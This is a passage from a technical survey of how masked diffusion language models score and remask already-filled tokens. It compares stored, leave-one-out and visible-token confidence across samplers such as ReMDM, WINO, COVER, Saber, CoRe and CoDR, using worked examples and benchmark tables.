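Because the weights also sum to 1, the expected number of tokens ReMDM-conf reopens per step is σ for the whole sequence, which is never more than one. With 500 filled tokens and σ = 0.02, basic ReMDM reopens about 10 tokens per step, while ReMDM-conf reopens about one every 50 steps. The pseudocode in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper uses these weights without a factor to scale them back up. If an implementation follows it literally, comparing the two versions at the same σ mixes the effect of choosing tokens by confidence with the effect of reopening far fewer of them.

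### Running confidence

LLaDA, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, comes with a sampler that fills the positions with the highest confidence first and never reopens them. He, Renz and colleagues (2025), in *MDPO*, replaced this rule with one they call running confidence remasking. Their sampler records the highest confidence that each position has reached so far:

rᵢ = max over all steps so far of p(token predicted at i ∣ partial state at that step)

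It then masks the positions with the lowest stored probabilities, including positions it filled earlier. It masks fewer positions at each step until the text is complete.

He and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "What is 1+1?" LLaDA's usual sampler picks the word "problem" at an early step with low confidence, cannot change it later, and ends with a wrong answer. With running confidence, other positions soon have higher scores than "problem", so the sampler reopens that word.

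A high record, however, can never fall. If a token gets 0.95 when the sequence is nearly empty, its position keeps that score even if the finished text makes the token almost impossible. The record is also kept per position, so a token can get a score that was computed for a different token. Suppose the network predicts "Paris" at some position with confidence 0.80, but the sampler keeps only one token at this step and another position has a higher score. At the next step, the network predicts "Rome" at the same position with confidence 0.40. The record is still 0.80, so the sampler keeps "Rome" ahead of a word elsewhere whose record is 0.70. ReMDM-conf would store 0.40 for "Rome".

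He and colleagues report that running confidence consistently improved LLaDA's results on mathematics and reasoning tasks. They compared it with a sampler that cannot reopen tokens, so the improvement supports reopening in general but does not show that a position's highest score is a better guide than its latest one.

### Results on code

Kim and colleagues compared samplers for LLaDA on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, while evaluating PRISM, their own trained scorer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

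| Problems | Steps | No remasking | Random remasking | ReMDM-conf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 256 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| HumanEval | 512 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| HumanEval | 1,024 | 36.6 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| MBPP | 256 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| MBPP | 512 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| MBPP | 1,024 | 31.9 | 32.9 | 32.5 |

At all three step counts on HumanEval, ReMDM-conf scored exactly the same as no remasking. Random remasking beat both by one problem out of 164 at 256 and 512 steps, and by about ten at 1,024. The standard error of a score near 40% is almost 4 points on a test this small, so even the largest gap is not conclusive. On MBPP, both kinds of remasking helped a little. ReMDM-conf was slightly ahead of random remasking at 256 and 512 steps and slightly behind at 1,024.

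Every remasking method reopened a fixed number of tokens in each block of text, so the low remasking rate in the ReMDM-conf formula can't explain its HumanEval results. Kim and colleagues tried several values for that number and reported the best result for each method. This gave both remasking methods an advantage over no remasking, but ReMDM-conf still gained nothing on HumanEval. The sampler always filled a position with the most probable token, so it may often have put the same token back, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

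A score for finished programs depends on both how well a sampler finds wrong tokens and how well it replaces them. Suppose a program has 10 wrong tokens. One sampler reopens 8 of them but puts the same token back in 7 of them, so it fixes one error. Another reopens only 3 and fixes them all. The second sampler gets closer to a working program, even though the first found more of the errors. Random remasking can therefore score higher than stored confidence even if stored confidence picks out more of the wrong tokens.

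Later steps can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. He et al. found that LLaDA's final answer was correct on 18.2% of the MATH-500 competition problems. On a further 9.8%, it had the correct answer at one or more of the 256 intermediate steps but finished with a wrong one. A remasking method can lower accuracy in the same way if it remasks correct tokens and replaces them with wrong ones.

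### Results on text, images and molecules

The gap between random remasking and stored confidence is much larger on open-ended text. The usual measure is MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and gives a score from 0 to 1. With a 170-million-parameter model and 1,024 steps, the scores were 0.042 without remasking, 0.051 with ReMDM-conf and 0.403 with random remasking. Kim and colleagues ran ReMDM-conf themselves and took the other two scores from Wang and colleagues.

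If their ReMDM-conf followed the published formula here, it remasked very few tokens, which would explain why it did little better than no remasking. The amount of remasking matters. When Wang and colleagues raised the cap on σ in random remasking from 0.008 to 0.2, MAUVE fell from 0.36 to 0.02 because the text became repetitive. The comparison of ReMDM-conf with no remasking is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the stored scores.

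Wang and colleagues' image results are mixed. They used a model that builds a picture from 256 tokens, and they measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. The table compares samplers at a sampling temperature of 0.8 with the best random version for each number of steps.

| Sampler | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 7.88 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
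| Best random remasking | 7.24 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| ReMDM-conf | 6.91 | 5.16 | 5.35 |

ReMDM-conf was the best of the three with 16 steps and the worst with 64. It had the best inception score, a second quality measure, at all three step counts.

The results for molecules are more favourable to stored confidence. Wang and colleagues generated small molecules as strings of characters and steered the model towards a chosen property. Adding the confidence weights clearly improved results for drug-likeness. For the number of rings, the benefit was smaller and appeared mainly at high remasking rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights protect relatively safe tokens when σ is large. Because the weights sum to 1, they also reduce the total amount of remasking, which alone could help at high rates.

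For LLaDA, Wang and colleagues replaced the weights with a stricter rule. The sampler filled 28 of 32 positions, then took 32 more steps. In each step, it reopened the tokens with the lowest stored probabilities and filled the same number of positions. It reopened one token per step in Countdown, a task in which the model combines three numbers to reach a fourth, and four per step in TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The Countdown score rose from 45.2% to 46.1%, each with a margin of error of 0.2 points. The main TruthfulQA score, which measures how much more an answer overlaps with correct answers than with plausible wrong ones, rose from 27.1 to 29.5.

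These gains are small but statistically clear. They show that the lowest stored scores can usefully guide a sampler that follows them strictly. However, part of the gain may come from the 32 extra steps the loop gave the model, since Wang and colleagues did not report a version of the same loop that reopened random tokens.

### Samplers with exact probabilities

Errors in the output can come from the network's probabilities or from the way the sampler uses them. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the sampler's errors by replacing the network's probabilities with exact ones. They used web text to build an artificial language with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. The forward–backward algorithm can then compute the exact probability of every token at every masked position,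 given all the filled ones. They gave these probabilities to several samplers, had each generate 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and compared how often each token followed each other token with the true rates. Since the probabilities were exact, any systematic difference had to come from the sampler.

With few steps, every masked diffusion sampler they tested got these rates substantially wrong. For most of them, the error disappeared only as the number of steps approached 1,024, or about one token per step. As with "eat a water bottle", the error arises because the sampler fills several positions in the same step. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that could begin with "They sell" or "She sells". If both are equally likely, each of the four words has an exact probability of 0.5 at its position, and a sampler that draws the two positions independently produces a mismatch such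 as "She sell" half the time. The stored confidences are both 0.5 whether or not the words agree, so no rule based on them could distinguish a match from a mismatch.

LLaDA's sampler was an exception, because its error remained even at 1,024 steps. Even with exact confidence values, its highest-confidence-first rule favoured a small set of common token sequences in this artificial language and produced repetitive text.

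Tang and colleagues also compared two versions of ReMDM. ReMDM-loop fills about 90% of the sequence, then repeatedly reopens random tokens and fills positions again before completing the text. ReMDM-conf came closer to the true rates than ReMDM-loop. MAUVE scores were high for both and differed little, so MAUVE can miss errors of this kind.

Tang and colleagues computed each token's confidence in ReMDM-conf from the current sequence instead of storing it, so its better result is not evidence for stored confidence. Their formula also treats every filled token as known, so all filled tokens get a confidence of 1 and equal weights. Taken literally, this version of ReMDM-conf reopens tokens at random too, but at most one per step on average, compared with about 18 per step while ReMDM-loop is in its loop.

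## Why a stored probability stops matching the current text

A token's stored confidence goes out of date to the extent that later tokens carry information about that token. If the probabilities are exact, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### How later tokens change the probability

Let z be the partial state when the sampler committed token v, and let R be the tokens it has filled in since. The probability of v in the fuller context is

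p(v ∣ z, R) = p(v ∣ z) × p(R ∣ v, z) / p(R ∣ z)

The first factor on the right is the stored confidence. The fraction is the probability of the later tokens, R, with v in place, divided by their probability with v's position still open. If the fraction is 1, R carries no information about v, and the stored confidence is still right. If R is five times less likely with v in place, the confidence should drop to a fifth of its old value. In the earlier train example, where "hour" follows "a", the fraction is about 0.007.

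How far a token's probability can rise or fall depends on its value when the token was committed. Since no probability can exceed 1, the fraction can't exceed 1/p(v ∣ z), but it can fall to zero. A token committed at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but fall by as much as 0.95, while a token committed at 0.30 can rise by up to 0.70 and fall by at most 0.30.

Averaged over all the ways the text could continue from z, the gains and losses cancel:

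Σ p(R ∣ z) × p(v ∣ z, R) = p(v ∣ z), summed over all possible R

A stale score can be well calibrated and still be a poor guide to whether a particular token is correct. Suppose a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.95. Later text supports 95 of them, raising their probability to 0.99, and counts against the other five, lowering theirs to 0.19. The average is still 0.95, and about 95 of the 100 tokens are correct, as the stored scores predicted. But about four of the five expected errors are among the five tokens that lost support, and the stored scores can't distinguish those tokens from the rest because all 100 have the same score.

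The average also limits how often a large drop can happen. If a token starts at 0.95, there is at most a 10% chance that its probability will later fall to 0.5 or lower. More frequent drops would pull the average below 0.95.

Both results assume that R comes from p(R ∣ z), as it would if someone revealed the rest of a real text. A sampler that fills later positions with v already in its input draws from p(R ∣ v, z) instead, which favours text that fits v. In the example, the supporting text then appears 99% of the time instead of 95%, and the average new probability rises to about 0.98 whether or not v was a good choice. The network's outputs may also not satisfy the formula, because it computes p(v ∣ z) and p(v ∣ z, R) in separate passes and nothing forces the two estimates to be consistent.

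A stored probability may stay almost exactly right after ten new commas but become useless after one new name, because some tokens affect the words around them much more than others. *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (2026) compares a model's uncertainty about nearby masked positions before and after the sampler commits a single token. Committing "Starbucks" reduced the uncertainty sharply, "2024" reduced it moderately, and punctuation hardly changed it. These measurements cover positions that were still masked, but a token that strongly affects what can fill those positions will also affect the probabilities of nearby words already in place.

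### Two Sudoku cells filled in one step

Suppose two open cells in a Sudoku row must hold a 3 and a 7, and the board allows either order. The exact probability of each digit in each cell is 0.5. If the sampler fills both cells in the same step, it draws each digit without seeing the other:

| Digits drawn | Chance | Stored confidences | Leave-one-out confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
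| 7 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The digits clash half the time, but the stored confidences are the same whether or not they clash. Leave-one-out confidence perfectly separates valid boards from clashing ones, and its average for each cell is still 0.5, as the averaging result requires.

In a controlled test, *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same failure rate in longer blocks of zeros and ones. Each block had to satisfy a parity constraint, which fixes whether the number of ones is odd or even. The Sudoku pair is a block of length two. If 3 stands for 0 and 7 for 1, the valid boards have an odd number of ones. The sampler had the exact probability of every digit, but when it drew the digits of a block independently, it broke the rule close to 50% of the time.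 Enumerating every possible block and drawing from the true joint distribution removed the error. Enumeration works for short strings of zeros and ones, but two words from a vocabulary of 100,000 already have 10 billion combinations.

A stored confidence can also be too low. Suppose the sampler puts a correct 3 in a Sudoku cell with a confidence of 0.3, because several other digits still look possible. Digits placed later in the same row, column and box then rule out the others. The leave-one-out confidence is now 1, but a threshold of 0.5 on the stored score still flags the 3. The same board might contain a 7, committed at 0.9, that now clashes with another 7 in its column. A rule that reopens the lowest stored score first would pick the correct 3 before either of the clashing 7s.

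Kim and colleagues use Sudoku to make this objection to ReMDM-conf. They define the quality of a filled cell as the leave-one-out probability of its digit on the current board. ReMDM-conf instead uses the digit's probability from when the sampler filled the cell, and they write that this score "can quickly become misaligned". Each Sudoku cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so a single new digit can change what 20 cells may hold. The two scores therefore have different targets, but the size of the gap between them depends on the task. It could be small in text where most of the later tokens are punctuation or predictable word endings.

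### Words chosen independently

The "She sell" example from Wang and colleagues works like the Sudoku pair when "They sell" and "She sells" are equally likely. Stored confidence does somewhat better when the odds are uneven. Suppose "They sell" has a probability of 0.7, "She sells" has a probability of 0.3, and the mismatched pairs are impossible. The sampler again draws both words in one step.

| Opening | Chance | Stored confidences | Leave-one-out confidences | Flagged by stored scores below 0.5 |
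|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sell | 0.49 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1, 1 | Nothing |
| She sells | 0.09 | 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 1 | Both words |
| They sells | 0.21 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 | "sells" |
| She sell | 0.21 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0 | "She" |

The threshold flags one word in each mismatch, and replacing that word would fix the sentence. But it also flags both words of the correct "She sells", because that opening is less common. The stored scores identify the rarer words, which here happen to include one from every mismatch. At even odds, the scores no longer help find the mismatches.

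Many samplers take the most probable token at each position instead of drawing at random. That always produces "They sell" in this example, but in others it can miss the most likely combination. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (Sun, Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial dataset of 100 sequences whose first two tokens are A′B in 35 cases, AB in 34, AB′ in 21 and A′B′ in 10. A perfectly trained model gives A a probability of 0.55 in the first position and B a probability of 0.69 in the second. Filling both at once therefore produces AB, although A′B is more common. Once B is filled in, the probability of A falls to 34/69, or 0.49, which makes A′ slightly more likely, but the stored probability for A is still 0.55.

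*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the sampler has to answer either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and filling both words in parallel makes "Harry Wars" the most likely output. This happens only if the sampler fills the words independently and the network's estimates for the two positions disagree slightly. With exact probabilities, "Harry" and "Potter" would be equally likely, so at least one real title would be at least as likely as "Harry Wars". Better estimates would therefore fix this case for a sampler that takes the top word at each position, but a sampler that draws at random would still write "Harry Wars" a quarter of the time if the two titles were equally likely.

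### What several confident tokens guarantee together

High confidence reduces the risk of a clash, but the protection weakens as the sampler fills more positions at once. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* gives limits on the joint probability of n tokens whose separate probabilities are p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The upper limit holds because a combination can't be more likely than its least likely part. Each token has a 1 − pᵢ chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of these chances. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit.

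| Tokens and confidence of each | Guaranteed joint probability | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 at 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 at 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 10 at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Tokens that are each likely on their own can be impossible together. Suppose a prompt asks for verdicts on ten statements and specifies that exactly one is false, without indicating which. The probability of "true" is 0.90 in every position, so a sampler with a threshold of 0.85 writes "true" ten times in one step. The stored confidences are all 0.90, although the list can't be right. Each leave-one-out confidence is 0, because the other nine "true" verdicts leave only "false" as an option. These fresh scores reveal the contradiction, but they flag all ten verdicts when only one needs to change.

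Batches of this size occur in practice. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) recorded the order in which DiffusionGemma, Google's open text diffusion model with about 25 billion parameters, settles its tokens. Its sampler accepted about 13 to 26 content tokens at a time. To guarantee a joint probability of 0.5 for 26 tokens, their separate probabilities would have to average about 0.98. This requirement covers the worst case, and most groups of words are much less tightly linked than the ten verdicts. DiffusionGemma's sampler also favours positions where the network's uncertainty is fairly low, and it can reopen positions it has accepted.

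### How confidence moves during decoding

A network usually has low confidence at positions far from any existing text. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* measured this with LLaDA on four sets of 100 prompts, ranging from simple questions to nonsense. At the start of generation, the probability of the best candidate fell steeply over the first 15 or so positions after the prompt. Further along, the best candidates were mostly commas and common words such as "and" and "the". A meaningful word committed that far from the prompt therefore tends to have a low stored score, which will be too low if the word fits the finished text.

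End-of-text markers are an exception. LLaDA's confidence rose again near the end of the sequence, where these markers were the most likely tokens. The paper treats this as a problem, because committing a marker too early leaves less room for the answer. But high confidence based on almost no text can also be accurate. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked DiffusionGemma for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. After one step, the model put nearly all the probability on padding in every position beyond about the 55th, and the finished answer was 50 tokens long.

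In *STaRR*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of individual positions from step to step. For most tokens, confidence first fluctuates, then settles at a low level, rises sharply within a few steps and levels off at a high value. Different tokens go through these stages at different times, and some skip a stage. To measure the change, they subtract the average confidence over the previous few steps from the current confidence. If a token had 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the previous three steps and now has 0.7, the difference is about 0.47.

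The stored score depends on when the sampler commits the token. In one example, the STaRR sampler, which lowers its threshold once a token's confidence has steadied, committed the word "classes" around step 11, when its confidence was near 0.7. A sampler with a fixed threshold of 0.9 did not commit the word until step 20, and then only because it had to commit at least one token per step. Two samplers can therefore choose the same word but store confidences from very different partial states of the text.

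Sun and colleagues also describe a group of "erratic" tokens whose confidence spikes several times and is unusually high early on. Storing confidence is riskiest for these tokens, because a sampler can commit one at a peak and keep the high score. The evidence is limited to ten school mathematics problems, and the group is loosely defined.

A token's confidence usually varies only slightly after the sampler commits it. This stability does not show that the token still fits, because the model now computes a visible-token confidence, with the token itself in the input.

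A token's position also matters when the evidence for it comes later in the text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the explanation after. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks and can change any of them at every step. At step 4, its top answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8 with high confidence. Eight squares, 21² to 28², lie strictly between the endpoints, and counting 400 itself, which is 20², would give nine.

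A sampler that committed the 9 at step 4 and never updated its score would have kept moderate confidence in an answer that the reasoning contradicted. It might also have produced different reasoning, because the 9 would have been in the input. Engels and colleagues saw other cases in which DiffusionGemma settled on an early answer and did not correct it. They present the square-number case as an observation and do not establish how often such corrections occur.

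The same run shows how scores tied to positions can go wrong. At step 3, the model was split about evenly between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the leading two-digit candidate. Each digit takes up one position, so the text after a one-digit answer starts one position earlier than it would after a two-digit answer. The scores at all the positions can therefore change even if the wording of the explanation stays the same.

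### Sparse context, parallel filling and changed neighbours

Wu and colleagues attribute confidence drift, the gap between stored and leave-one-out confidence, to two causes. The sampler commits some tokens when little of the text exists, and it predicts tokens committed in the same step without conditioning any of them on the others. In samplers that replace tokens already in place, those replacements are a third cause.

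| Cause | What is wrong with the old input | Does filling one token per step prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse early context | Later text is missing | No |
| Parallel filling | Tokens chosen in the same step are missing | Yes |
| Changed neighbours | It contains tokens that are no longer there | No |

Sparse context makes scores outdated even when the sampler makes no errors. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) points out that with exact probabilities, a sampler that fills one position at a time produces correct samples in any order. By the chain rule, p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b ∣ a) for two tokens, so drawing a first and then b given a yields each pair with the right probability. But the stored confidence of a is p(a), while its leave-one-out confidence is p(a ∣ b), and a large gap between them can occur in a good text.

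Missing text can make a freshly computed score misleading too. Kim and colleagues attribute low scores for token quality early in generation to the lack of later text rather than to bad tokens. When they generated open-ended text, they allowed remasking only in the second half of the steps. They computed scores from the current partial text, so a low early score could rise as the text filled in, whereas a stored one would stay low.

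Parallel filling adds errors that better training alone can't remove. *ParallelBench* (2025) derives a minimum gap between the true distribution of texts and any distribution that independent filling can produce. The size of this gap depends on how strongly the tokens are linked. For the two Sudoku cells, it is one bit, because two boards are valid and equally likely, but independent filling spreads its probability over four.

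If the tokens are not linked, this gap is zero, and filling them together does no harm. *Walk fast but be careful* uses this in artificial tasks about random walks, where the model fills in a path between two known endpoints. Once the midpoint is in place, the two halves of the path no longer depend on each other, so the sampler can fill a point in each half in the same step. In the updating formula, each new point's fraction with respect to the other is 1, so filling both together makes neither score outdated. Text rarely splits into independent parts like this, since a pronoun can depend on a name several sentences away.

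Changing a neighbouring word differs from adding one because it alters the old context. Suppose a sampler commits "London" with probability 0.97 in a sentence about a bridge over the Thames, and a later step changes "Thames" to "Seine". The updating formula no longer applies to the stored score, because z includes a word that is not in the current text. The averaging result doesn't apply either, so it no longer limits the share of large drops.

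*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) studies models with an editing step that overwrites a token with the network's current most probable choice. If nearby tokens are wrong, the replacement may be wrong too, and the network then conditions its later predictions on it as it does on any other token. Remasking the token at least removes the misleading word from the input, although the sampler may still fill the gap with another wrong token.

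Remasking can also make other tokens' scores outdated. When ReMDM-conf replaces a token, every other token keeps a score computed when that position was masked or held an earlier token. Even a good replacement can therefore make the scores of surrounding tokens less reliable.

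## Recomputing confidence in the current context

Computing a token's leave-one-out confidence updates its stale score exactly, but it takes a separate forward pass for every token. A sampler that checked 100 filled tokens after each of 50 steps would add 5,000 passes to the 50 used to generate the text. Frković and colleagues ran such a sampler as a reference. It scored only the filled tokens in the current block of 32 positions, but still needed about 14 times as many passes as the approximation they were testing.

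Several methods approximate this score with less computation and without retraining the model. They differ in how much text they hide when they score a token, and in whether they use the new score alone or how far it has fallen from an earlier score.

### Hiding a token only from itself

*Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sampler called WINO, which adds one mask to the end of the input for each position in the block the model is currently writing. Each added mask has the same position number as one of the positions in the block, so the network makes a second prediction for that place in the text.

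Positions in the network exchange information through attention, and programmers can block chosen connections. WINO stops real positions from receiving information from shadow positions, so the real positions' predictions don't change. It also stops each shadow position from receiving information from the real token at its own place, though the shadow position can still use the rest of the text. In "eat a water bottle", the first shadow position uses "a water bottle" but not "eat", and its output includes a probability for "eat". The same forward pass that fills new positions therefore also scores all the filled ones.

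WINO uses a low threshold for filling a position, between 0.5 and 0.7, and a high one for keeping it, usually 0.9. It can therefore remask a token even when the newer context supports it more, such as one filled at 0.65 whose shadow score has risen to 0.85. To prevent endless loops, WINO's code always remasks fewer tokens than the sampler has just filled.

The shadow score only approximates a leave-one-out score. The shadow position can't draw on "eat" directly, but it can draw on neighbours such as "a", whose internal representation already contains some information about "eat" after the first layer. Frković and colleagues note that the two scores would be identical only in a single-layer network.

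Hong and colleagues compared WINO with LLaDA filling one token per step. Both wrote 256 tokens in blocks of 128.

| Task | One token per step, 256 passes | WINO | WINO's passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.2% | 75.8% | 42 |
| MATH-500 | 32.0% | 34.2% | 74 |
| HumanEval | 37.8% | 42.1% | 93 |
| MBPP | 36.4% | 36.4% | 97 |
| Countdown | 24.2% | 33.2% | 106 |
| Sudoku | 14.2% | 15.2% | 132 |

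With remasking switched off and a filling threshold of 0.6, accuracy on GSM8K was 70.3% in 35 passes, so remasking added 5.5 points and took about seven more passes. On Sudoku, WINO gained only one point. Finding a clash helps little if the network can't supply the right digit, and LLaDA solves few of these puzzles with either sampler.

*Stop the Flip-Flop* (Xiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra row of masks. Its sampler, COVER, picks a few filled tokens at each step and masks them in the input of the next pass. Masking alone would also remove them from the context of every position the sampler is trying to fill, so COVER saves part of the previous pass. In attention, each position has a key, which determines how much weight other positions put on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. COVER gives all other positions the chosen tokens' keys and values from the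 previous pass, when those tokens were still in the input.

A masked position must not receive its own saved key and value, or it would simply recover the hidden token. COVER removes them with a correction to the attention weights. Let α be the weight on the position's own saved key, and let δ be the change in its raw attention score when the mask's key replaces the saved one. The weights on all other positions are divided by

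r = 1 + α(e^δ − 1)

and the position's weight on itself becomes αe^δ / r. If α = 0.5 and e^δ = 0.2, then r = 0.6. The position's weight on itself falls from 0.50 to 0.17, and the total weight on the other positions rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Xiang and colleagues call the result a faithful leave-one-out check, but the correction closes only the direct route. The neighbours still receive the saved values, so they can pass information about the hidden token back to its position, as in WINO.

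COVER chooses which tokens to check with the score

−log p(xⱼ) × (1 + a) / (1 + b)

Here p(xⱼ) is the network's latest probability for the token, a is the attention from still-masked positions to the token, and b is the attention from the token to newly filled positions. The score is higher for doubtful tokens that influence the remaining text, and lower for tokens whose saved keys and values will probably soon be out of date. If n tokens are in place and a share π of them score above the average, COVER checks √(nπ) of them, rounded up, which is 5 when n is 100 and π is 0.25.

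COVER keeps a checked token if the network still rates it most likely at that position. If a different token is now most likely and its probability is above the filling threshold, COVER substitutes it immediately. Otherwise it remasks the position. The first rule keeps tokens with a probability of 0.85, which WINO would remask even though no other token is more likely.

With LLaDA generating 256 tokens in blocks of 64, COVER reached 77.3% accuracy on GSM8K in 52 passes, compared with 74.9% in 256 passes when decoding one token per step. When Xiang and colleagues removed the saved keys and values, so that checked tokens disappeared from the context of every position, accuracy fell only to 76.5%, but decoding took 123 passes. Hiding a token only from itself therefore mainly improves speed.

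### Scoring a token that is still in the input

*Saber* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses visible-token confidence, which doesn't require masking filled tokens. At each step, its sampler fills every position where the top candidate's probability is at least the average confidence stored so far. It then recomputes the confidence of the older tokens with the new ones in place, and remasks those whose confidence has fallen the most since the previous step. The number it remasks is a fixed fraction of the number it has just filled, with a minimum of one.

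Comparing neighbouring steps can understate a gradual loss of confidence. A token whose confidence goes from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 never loses more than 0.10 in one step. A token that drops from 0.99 to 0.80 in one step is reopened first, although it has lost less in total. Saber's minimum also makes it reopen a token even when every score has risen. Dong and colleagues report that Saber raised the share of coding problems solved by an average of 1.9% over the usual samplers while running much faster.

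Frković and colleagues compared shadow scores, exact leave-one-out scores and visible-token scores inside the same sampler, WINO. They ran it on HumanEval with LLaDA and a remasking threshold of 0.8.

| Score | Result on HumanEval | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The reference | About 14 times WINO's passes |
| Shadow | Matches leave-one-out | No extra passes, but a longer input |
| Visible-token | No better than never remasking | No extra passes |

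In a separate run without remasking, the shadow and leave-one-out predictions had the same top candidate in more than 96% of cases. Agreement on the top candidate doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank doubtful tokens similarly, and samplers remask only a small share of positions. The two methods' matching accuracy is better evidence that information leaking through neighbours does little harm here.

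Visible-token confidence may have failed because standard training never covers predictions at filled positions. However, this test used a fixed threshold, while Saber uses the change in the score, which could be informative even if the level is not.

Visible-token confidence works better in at least one model of images and text. In *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) masked some of the image tokens in captioned photographs and replaced some of the remaining ones with wrong tokens. Over 2,000 samples, the pretrained model gave the original tokens clearly higher visible-token probabilities than the replacements. Artificial replacements may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes, but visible-token confidence also helped when the model generated images itself. Remasking by this confidence raised Lumina-DiMOO's score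 from 0.86 to 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. ReMDM, which uses stored confidence, reached 0.87.

### Hiding many tokens in one pass

A sampler can also mask many filled tokens at once and score them all in a single pass. Each score is then based on less context than leave-one-out confidence uses.

The sampler in *CoRe* (Zhai, Mollah and colleagues, 2026) masks the 32 filled positions with the smallest margin between the probabilities of the network's top two candidates. It runs the network once and finds which of the masked tokens has the lowest probability in this reduced context. It replaces that token with the network's new first choice, which may be the same token. The sampler does this at every eighth step in the middle half of generation, which adds eight passes to a run of 128 steps and changes at most eight tokens.

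In one example, LLaDA had written "result = = []", which is not valid Python. CoRe changed the second equals sign to "list" at step 40 and the square brackets to parentheses at step 48, giving "result = list()".

CoDR, a method from Wu and colleagues, scores every filled token after an ordinary sampler has completed a block. It divides the filled positions into k groups by taking every k-th position, then masks and scores one group at a time. With the default k = 2, the first pass masks the even-numbered positions and the second masks the odd-numbered ones. If k equalled the number of filled tokens, each group would contain one token and the scores would be exact leave-one-out confidences.

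CoDR can miss a contradiction because it masks tokens in groups. Suppose two Sudoku cells must hold a 3 and a 7, in some order, and the sampler puts a 3 in both in one step, each with a stored confidence of 0.5. If one cell is at an even position and the other at an odd one, each 3 is visible while the network scores the other. Both recomputed scores are 0, and CoDR detects the contradiction. If both cells are at even positions, CoDR masks them together, so each 3 scores 0.5 again and the contradiction goes undetected.

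After the k passes, CoDR subtracts each recomputed score from the stored one to get the confidence drift. Its default rule remasks every token with a positive drift. The base sampler then fills the remasked positions and stores their new confidences. Three invented cases show how the rule works.

| Stored | Recomputed | Drift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.57 | Remask |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | Keep |
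| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Remask |

The first two tokens have the same current confidence, so a rule based on that alone would treat them alike. CoDR remasks only the first, which has lost most of its support. This could avoid remasking tokens whose low scores are harmless. A word such as "school", which competes with many other suitable destinations, probably also had a low probability when the sampler committed it, so its drift would be small. The third token's confidence has hardly changed, but the default rule remasks it anyway.

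The table below summarises the five methods with their usual settings.

| Method | Text available when scoring a token | Reason to reopen or replace it | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WINO | All except the token itself | Score below 0.9 | A longer input in every pass |
| COVER | All except the token itself | No longer the first choice | Saved keys and values |
| Saber | All, including the token | Among the largest falls since the previous step | A second scoring pass per step, as its pseudocode is written |
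| CoRe | All except 32 contested tokens | Lowest score among the 32 | One pass every eight steps in the middle half |
| CoDR | All except every second filled token | Any fall since the sampler committed it | Two passes per block, plus refilling |

### Drift against current confidence alone

Wu and colleagues tested whether the stored score adds any information once a fresh one is available. They used LLaDA with Fast-dLLM, a sampler that fills every position above a confidence threshold and leaves filled positions unchanged. After each block, they remasked tokens by different rules and let the sampler refill them. They ran the tests on the 164 HumanEval problems and 500 problems from GSM8K.

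| Rule for remasking | HumanEval solved | Remasked per answer | Changed after refilling | GSM8K solved | Remasked per answer | Changed after refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.68% | 0 | n/a | 76.0% | 0 | n/a |
| Random, 4.5% of tokens | 42.68% | 50.9 | 0.21% | 76.0% | 51.3 | 0.28% |
| Random, 20% of tokens | 42.68% | 227.6 | 0.27% | 75.8% | 229.7 | 0.27% |
| Six lowest current scores per block | 42.68% | 48.0 | 4.83% | 76.8% | 48.0 | 5.43% |
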